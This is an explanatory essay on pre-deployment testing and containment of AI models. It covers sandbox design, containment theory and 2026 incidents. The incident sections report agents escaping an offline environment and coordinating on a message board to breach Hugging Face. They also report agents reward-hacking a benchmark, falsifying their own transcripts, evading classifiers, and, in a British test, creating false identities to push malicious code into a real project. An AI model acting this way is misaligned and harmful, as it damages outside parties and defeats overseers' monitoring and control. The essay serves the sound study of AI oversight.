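# Whether AI systems can be reliably contained and tested before deployment, and what this implies for external oversight

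## The claim that testing before release is enough

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release, by the company that built it or by outsiders. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind the Claude and GPT models, rely heavily on it when deciding whether to release a new model to the public. These are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a computer terminal, so that it can work through many steps by itself. An agent can use the skills it needs to repair software to break into it, and a model that can explain virology to a student can also explain it to someone who intends harm. Developers therefore test for dangerous abilities and bad conduct before release.

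Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks with guidance from over 100 experts. These frameworks set out which test results call for which precautions. The report notes that most such risk management is still voluntary.

### From sandbox to system card

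Testing begins long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for running tests. This containment is meant to prevent a model in training or under test from affecting anything outside its assigned environment. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company, often before any public release. At that stage, OpenAI monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend. External deployment adds protections against misuse at scale.

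Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows most of these steps for one release. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, published at release; this one came out on 24 July 2026. Anthropic usually saves and tests snapshots of a model at several points in training. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and refusal training that developers add to limit harm. Testers need this version because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. Anthropic bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release and the trend across earlier snapshots.

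The developer then compares the test results with thresholds. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind.

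Anthropic placed Opus 5 between the two thresholds, a decision that relied partly on judgment. It acknowledged that it was hard to be fully confident about CB-1 and treated the model as having crossed that threshold as a precaution. For CB-2, Opus 5 matched another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on the automated tests and scored slightly higher on some of them. Anthropic cited further evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field and concluded that Opus 5 fell short of the threshold.

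Treating the model as CB-1 meant adding protections. Anthropic lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, rapid responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), and security against theft of the model itself. With these in place, Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk from such weapons low but not negligible.

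Anthropic also used Opus 5 internally and found through monitoring that it occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal, and it rated the overall alignment risk "very low".

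The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives no outsider a vote on safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends their level and type, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Under these rules, a company can still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI commits to holding back a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model on 3 September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for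 biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which Anthropic gives as its reason for being able to offer the model to everyone. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos. So when a company says that one of its most capable models passed its tests, it can mean that the tests found many dangerous capabilities and the company then satisfied itself that its safeguards would keep them from people who would misuse them.

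### What the tests measure, and who runs them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. A propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when left to choose, for instance whether it deceives a user to get a task done. Safeguard tests measure how well the filters, monitors and refusals withstand people trying to defeat them. These differences matter when interpreting results, as in Anthropic's test of whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed, and the fully trained version refused the tasks. The low score is evidence that the model lacks the ability, while the refusals reflect its training and would count for much less if users found a way to undo them.

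Who does the testing also matters. Most of the results for Opus 5 came from internal evaluation, which a developer designs, runs and interprets itself. Outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed some. Outsiders work on terms the developer agrees to. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. It had access through the programming interface and some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

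Such work can still change a product. The biosecurity group SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its outer classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so SecureBio had found a weakness in one layer of the defence. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

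An external audit goes beyond testing, with an independent party using non-public information to check a developer's systems, practices and safety claims. METR's separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic comes closer to an audit than the evaluation of Mythos 5.2, because it drew on much more internal information. Government oversight rests on legal authority, while testers and most auditors depend on an invitation. Anthropic, for example, keeps a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

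### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that testing is enough can mean that passing the developer's internal tests establishes that a model is safe, or, more weakly, that passing lowers the risk enough to justify release.

The strong claim is about the model, so a single dangerous model that passes every test refutes it. The weak claim is about a decision and can survive an occasional bad outcome, but unlike the strong claim, it depends on a view of how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it on behalf of everyone else. Both claims require that a dangerous model be less likely to pass the tests than a safe one, since otherwise passing would not be evidence of safety.

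Developers' announcements sometimes come close to the strong form of the claim. Anthropic, for example, introduced Claude Fable 5 as a model it had made safe for general use. Developers' technical documents mostly keep to the weak form, with phrases such as "sufficiently minimized" and "low but still not negligible" that imply some risk remains. The ratings also change. Alignment risk was rated "very low" in July, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated it "low" by September.

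OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group inside the company. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the case showed the value of "iterative deployment", which means releasing in stages and learning from each. This approach does not fit the strong claim that testing before release is enough, because it assumes that use will reveal problems that tests missed.

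Even the weak claim depends on judgement about how to turn scores into a verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for those models, calls Anthropic's marginal threshold assessments "a function of vibes". He adds that the decisions are usually good, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2, though he would like to know what higher score would have put it above. He disagrees about the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In September, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling in its pace of development as a reason to place Opus 5.5 below that threshold. By Mowshowitz's account, METR has since estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Because the best guess is just under a doubling and the range extends well past it, the estimate can support either verdict.

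The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides evidence against the strong claim. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish test settings from real-world deployment. Models also more often exploit loopholes in evaluations to score well in ways the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Test results can therefore differ from how a model behaves after release, and dangerous capabilities could go undetected. These findings do not refute the weak claim, at least for now, because less reliable tests might still justify a release if the developer compensates with other protections. The report describes several companies that did this in 2025. They released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological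 weapons.

### How the conclusion depends on its premises

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its merit is that it brings the premises into the open. Anthropic does not set out its influence-campaign result in this way, but the result makes a convenient example:

1. To run a covert influence campaign by itself, a model needs at least a certain level of skill.
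2. In tests, a version of Opus 5 without safeguards scored well below that level.
3. So Opus 5 cannot run such a campaign by itself.
4. So, as far as such campaigns are concerned, Opus 5 is safe to release.

Most of the difficulty lies in inferring "cannot" from a low score, because testers would also see a low score if they had given the model poor tools or instructions, or if it had held back. Going from "cannot" to "safe to release" requires assuming that users will get the same model the testers had, with no better equipment, and that a campaign run jointly by the model and a person is not a worry. The opening premise is a judgement about influence campaigns that no score from Opus 5 can confirm. The argument also covers only one kind of harm. To say "safe to release" without qualification, a developer needs a similar argument for every other serious harm, plus a reason to believe that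 the list of harms is complete.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follows this pattern closely. Its case on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. One is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Another is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four sub-claims support this, and Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two, so the conclusion is more confident than any of its parts. That is justified if the four lines of evidence are reasonably independent, but a flaw common to several of them would remove much of the added confidence. Anthropic lists some possible shared flaws under "limitations". For example, its models may be better at covert action than it believes, or more aware that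 they are being tested.

For any model and any harm, six things must be true for passing the developer's tests to show that the model is safe to deploy.

1. The environment holds. The model stays inside the sandbox, so the testing itself does no damage. (In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents that bear on this, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted.)
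2. Tests reveal what the model can do. This takes good elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and an absence of sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model.
3. The model behaves in use as it did under test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is the obvious threat here.
4. The developer ran enough tests, across enough situations, to catch failures that are rare or that need unusual circumstances.
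5. The tested system is the one people use, with the same safeguards and tools, and harm begins only at release. If a model can do damage during internal deployment, a test that guards the public launch comes too late.
6. The developer judges the results soundly and reports them fully, although it has money and reputation riding on the answer.

The strong claim needs all six, while the weak claim can tolerate shortfalls that the developer knows about, because the developer can leave a margin for them. Anthropic did this when it treated Opus 5 as CB-1 without being sure. A developer can't leave a margin for errors that nobody suspects. The six also don't fail independently. A model that recognises a test could both hide an ability and behave better than usual, and the developer would then unknowingly judge it on a record that was wrong about both.

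## How a test environment isolates a model, and whether isolation can be guaranteed

Keeping a model inside its test environment is mostly the old computer security problem of running a program you do not trust. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) treated the testing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, as a special case of this problem. The nearest precedent they found was malicious software, which analysts also run in isolation. AI testers also need results they can trust, and an agent that can alter its own test record makes those results unreliable even if it never reaches the internet.

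Today's AI agents usually run on servers outside the sandbox. The model produces text, and a separate program extracts the commands, runs them in the sandbox and sends back the output. Isolation therefore mainly has to stop those commands from having effects outside the sandbox.

### The layers of a sandbox

The innermost layer is a software container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated part of an operating system. Programs in it can use only the files and resources that the tester allows, but they share the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so an agent that takes complete control of that system still controls only the simulation. Both kinds of isolation can fail. Babcock and colleagues pointed to flaws that had recently been discovered in virtual machines and operating-system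 sandboxes. They also worried about graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, because these shared memory with the host machine but lacked the protections of ordinary processors.

Network rules control which other machines the sandbox can reach. The strictest rule is an air gap, which allows no connections. Babcock and colleagues thought an air gap was harder to maintain than it sounds, partly because developers may create connections to work around technical problems.

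Agents that write software constantly need to install packages of other people's code. Testers can keep a local store of approved packages so that the agent doesn't need the open internet to fetch them. This also keeps malicious packages out, though the store is one more machine that the agent can connect to. Testers should also limit the credentials in the sandbox, which are the passwords and digital keys that open other systems. Babcock and colleagues recommended the security principle of least privilege for AGI, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. If the sandbox contains no key to the tester's other systems, an agent that breaks out will find it harder to get into them.

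Logs of what the agent did must be stored where the agent cannot change them. Babcock and colleagues also asked for a secure reset after each test, and for isolation between tests so that no information passes from one to another. Internet access can undo that isolation. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left on a public website, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

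Live monitoring is meant to catch a bad action in time to stop the run. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) built an early monitor for agents on the open internet. It checked actions in context, stopped a test that crossed a safety boundary, and ranked suspect behaviour for people to examine. They measured it against a simulated hostile agent, then used it in real tests of AutoGPT, an early agent program, and found several limitations that better agents would expose further. Three years later, such monitoring was still not universal. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that tests should not be run without monitoring, and that its absence was the common failure in the 2026 incidents, which otherwise had different causes.

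Finally, testers need an off-switch that the agent cannot reach. Babcock and colleagues wanted tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down and that the system can neither remove nor inspect in detail. But even a perfect off-switch cannot recall a message the agent has already sent.

### Isolation against realism

A completely sealed model would be useless to test, because no information could get out, not even a pass or a fail. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's observation that a truly leakproof system, one that lets no information out, "is impossible, or at least pointless".

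In practice, testers want much more than that. An agent can't show how well it repairs a large program or attacks a network without the right tools. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download such tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. But an agent can also use an internet connection to attack systems outside the test environment.

Babcock and colleagues classified containment methods by the burden they impose. A "light" method takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, while a "heavy" one severely hinders the system's performance, development or usefulness, for example by allowing an AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought light methods were enough for AI research in 2016 but unlikely to be enough for systems that could improve themselves.

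Compromises between full isolation and open internet access include simulated networks, saved copies of websites, and short lists of permitted addresses. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It is now building them into its cyber tests, and it requires testers to justify internet access, which they used to grant by default. These compromises make tests somewhat less realistic, and a crude imitation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

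The tests with the most dangerous tasks often have the fewest protections, because testers remove filters to see a model's full ability. Anthropic does this with its helpful-only versions. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off for its July test and describes this as common practice in frontier evaluations. These tests are riskier than ordinary use because the agent has a task that rewards breaking into things, in a configuration the public cannot get, and sometimes with an open connection. In a released product, a classifier might block an attack whether a malicious user asked for it or the model tried it as a way to finish a job. In a test of full ability, the sandbox and the people watching it have to stop the attack instead.

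Unlike most products, an advanced AI system could do harm before it is released. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) contrasts AI with a car, whose faulty brake line is of little concern to the public until the car is on public roads.

### Oracles and gatekeepers

Well before agents of this kind existed, theorists asked whether limiting a very capable system's contact with the world could make it safe. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They reviewed methods of controlling one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The danger remains because its answers influence whoever reads them.

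The best-known illustration is a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, even though they would have earned money by refusing. Others repeated the result. Babcock and colleagues inferred that testers should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence. A few games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they make it hard to rely on a human gatekeeper.

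Babcock and colleagues describe how an AGI could break out of its test environment without persuading anyone or wanting to escape. In their example, an AGI learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number its score field can hold. If the software that reads the score can hold larger numbers, the AGI has a reason to look for a flaw in that software too. If it found one, it would be running code on a real server.

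The test that would show whether a system is safe to test may therefore be unsafe itself. Babcock and colleagues proposed defence in depth, with several layers of containment that an attacker would have to break one at a time, from the inside out. Detectors would give developers time to shut the system down between breaches. They knew of no available software that met all their requirements, but thought developers could build it largely from existing techniques.

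### The halting-problem argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no engineering could make containment total, because of a limit on what any computer can work out. Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this in finite time for every program and input.

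Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. They show that no such procedure can exist.

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) exists, always finishes and is always right.
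2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I and, if T finishes, goes on to run a routine that harms humans.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because T is a pure computation with no connection to the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. It returns "true" if T halts on I, and "false" if T runs for ever.
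5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the brightest humans, they assume it can run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a perfect checker for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replies that engineers care about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

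One of the examples in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper later turned out to support this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before halting, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. The paper mentioned about 40 programs with five internal states whose behaviour nobody had settled. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

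CSER also suggests that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but this does not suit current agents well, since people use them to write and run code. Verifying the model itself is not realistic either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that developers arrive at the behaviour of such systems by experiment during training, which leaves their inner workings opaque.

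However, testers can confine a model without predicting what it will do. In Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, a control strategy must stop harmful actions and allow all others, and the problem is unsolvable because the strategy must do both. A tester who unplugs the network cable stops harmful and harmless actions alike, and doesn't have to tell them apart. The proof itself relies on this kind of isolation in step 3, where T is harmless because nothing connects it to the world. A time limit also helps, because testers don't need to know whether a program would ever halt if the test ends after six hours.

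Only the sandbox then needs verifying. It is ordinary software, and CSER notes that engineers have formally verified an operating system. Physical limits also have gaps. Korzekwa cites Israeli researchers who used the memory of a computer without a Wi-Fi card to transmit data wirelessly. But that is a flaw in a particular kind of box, which someone can find and fix, and it is unrelated to Turing's theorem.

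Alfonseca and colleagues have themselves moved some way towards this position. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper, called strict containment impossible in principle and added no qualification. The 2021 version says "total containment" and adds that approximate methods would leave, at best, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, which most engineers would gladly accept.

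The argument does have some force when testers open a connection to make the test more realistic. A filter then has to let useful traffic through and stop harmful traffic, so a person or program must judge harm case by case. No general procedure can do this perfectly.

### Agents that nobody could safely test

A test may be invalid even if the sandbox holds. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, argues that this would be the case for some advanced agents. It concerns long-term planning agents, algorithms that prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. Its main example is reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. People can withhold the reward, so an agent that plans far better than they do would have a strong incentive to remove their control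 over it, if it had the opportunity.

Testers could find out whether a particular agent would do so by giving it a real opportunity, but then it might succeed. They could instead stage a fake opportunity, but this works only while the agent is fooled. Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy Podcast that tricking agents will work for a while, until one of them recognises the trick, realises that only agents that pass get deployed, and pretends to be aligned. Years of successful experiments on weaker agents would not show how that agent would behave. Since testing is unlikely to uncover the danger, Cohen and colleagues propose banning the building of sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

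How far this applies to real systems is debatable. In the same interview, Cohen said the language models of the time were reinforcement learners only in a technical sense, and weak ones, because their strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more, so models are now closer to full reinforcement learners, but that does not establish that such training produces an agent whose goal is to maximise reward. Cohen also grants that some long-term planning agents would be benign, but says nobody knows how to make one reliably.

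Testers also have an option between offering a real escape and a fake one. They can leave a way out of an inner layer that leads only to an outer layer they control. An agent that takes it reveals that it will try to escape, at little risk to anyone. Such tests can still catch something, because current models sometimes misbehave in plain view of their testers, as AISI found in July. Cohen would presumably answer that a capable enough agent would suspect the outer layer and stay put. That seems right, and it means that this kind of test becomes less useful as models improve, at a rate nobody can predict.

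Another option is to limit the system's abilities or goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and others, 2025) argues that a narrow AI without expert knowledge of hacking or persuasion could not by itself escape human control, even if it were superhuman in its own field. The paper allows for exceptions, such as several narrow systems combining complementary skills. A more practical difficulty is that companies sell their leading models for programming, and many programming skills are also useful for hacking.

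Cohen has also designed an agent that would have no motive to escape. It works in a sealed room, in episodes, and aims only for reward within the current episode. When a person in the room wants to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect that episode's reward. He concedes that such an agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency. If designs like this work, the argument in *Science* applies to only some advanced agents.

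Cohen accepts that the ban would cover some harmless systems. It would also need a measurable stand-in for capability. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that limits on the computing power used in training are insufficient for agents that reason and plan while they run, and proposes that regulators look instead at the sequences of actions that agents take by themselves.

### A guarantee and an engineering estimate

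A guarantee of isolation would have to cover every model, every input and every flaw in the sandbox, including those nobody has found. Engineers in other fields do not work to that standard. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that commercial aviation allows for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, as long as they occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Engineers are confident in this figure because they understand almost completely how the critical parts work. They set out that understanding in a structured argument much like a safety case, then support it with testing and experience in service.

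Engineers cannot understand AI models in that way, so Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the models as little as possible and surround them with "guards", simpler systems, some of which engineers can build and check by conventional means. A sandbox is one such guard. They warn that a guard may itself need AI if it has to perceive its surroundings, and some layers of a sandbox present a similar problem. An engineer can check a rule that blocks every connection except one, but a monitor that has to distinguish a malicious contribution to a public software project from legitimate ones needs judgement, probably from another model, and its error rate is much harder to determine.

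The chance of escape from the whole sandbox depends on whether these layers fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three layers stops 99 out of 100 escape attempts. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in a million gets through. If they all fail together, for instance because of a single configuration mistake, one in a hundred gets through. Babcock and colleagues noted that an attack through the system's outputs can bypass several layers at once, which makes full independence unlikely.

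Any such figure also depends on how strong the attacker is assumed to be, so it goes out of date as attackers get stronger. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

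## The containment failures of 2026

AISI's precautions had fallen behind its models, and so had those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. During 2026, agents at these three companies also reached and interfered with outsiders' systems. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment the company had meant to keep offline and spent three days inside another firm's systems.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

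In many of its training and testing runs, OpenAI gave agents no direct access to the internet. The agents fetched software packages from a local store, which could reach the internet to download them.

The incident began during training, on a task similar to office work. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open offline. It tried to reach them through the package store and failed. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a file for its task, left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, helped in part by information from the board.

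Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow. This was more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The observation did not lead to a wider response. In its summary of findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered one.

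On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator control of the package store. The next day a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

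Heavy agent activity continued until it brought the store down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and launched a rebuilt store. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier.

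Rebuilding the store erased the messages but not what the agents had learned. Most of the later activity came from an internal research model that had been in training during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed in public, and shared them on the board. From 11 to 13 July agents used these and several unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

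The attack had mostly died down before anyone intervened. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data.

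On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents had also attacked the company's own research infrastructure and gained administrator access to a cluster. Some of these agents ran on another internal model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra, and reused key material that earlier agents had left behind. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

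### Tasks without a solution

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from material that OpenAI showed them on its premises. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated through the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The figures are approximate because the investigators could not read all the material in the time available. They left most of the analysis to AI agents, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and caught a number of errors in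 the agents' work.

The design of ExploitGym explains much of why so many agents ended up on the board. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In some programs the weakness cannot be used this way, so the task has no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators put the share of such tasks at 30 to 40%. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to end up there.

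The agents then engaged in reward hacking on an unusual scale. Within hours they had worked out the flags without completing the tasks. OpenAI's automated scorer would have accepted those flags. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a further check on whether an agent used the intended weakness, and they proceeded as if OpenAI ran that check too, which it did not. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and this earned them no extra marks.

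Accounts of why they attacked Hugging Face differ. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models wanted test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI agent classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It concluded that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had little time to check these classifications and note that the two motives are hard to tell apart. The difference still matters for testing, because a stolen answer spoils the result of one task, whereas a way of fooling the scorer could spoil the results of all of them.

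Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, so that those parts did not show what the agent had actually run. All the examples they found were small trials and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contained the altered passages, so either those logs are a separate record or the two findings conflict. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a human reader.

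OpenAI traces much of this conduct to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the software offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the internal model's training runs. The company had also deliberately trained that model to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

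In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. A few agents declined to take part. Another hesitated to do unauthorised harm, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Some also gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task and had no test for what a thousand of them might do together.

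### An open connection in a British test

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skill, and ran seven models on them in 122 runs. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

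About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of Sol's 35. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online.

In that main effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was careful.

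No agent escaped from the sandbox. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the agents made no attempt to break into the institute's own systems. The failure was different in kind from OpenAI's, where the agents defeated a barrier between them and the internet, and a stronger barrier might have held. AISI's barrier worked as designed, and strengthening it would have changed nothing, because the harmful traffic went through a connection the testers had opened. The testers had relied on the models to behave well. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

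### Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, the earliest in April, in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

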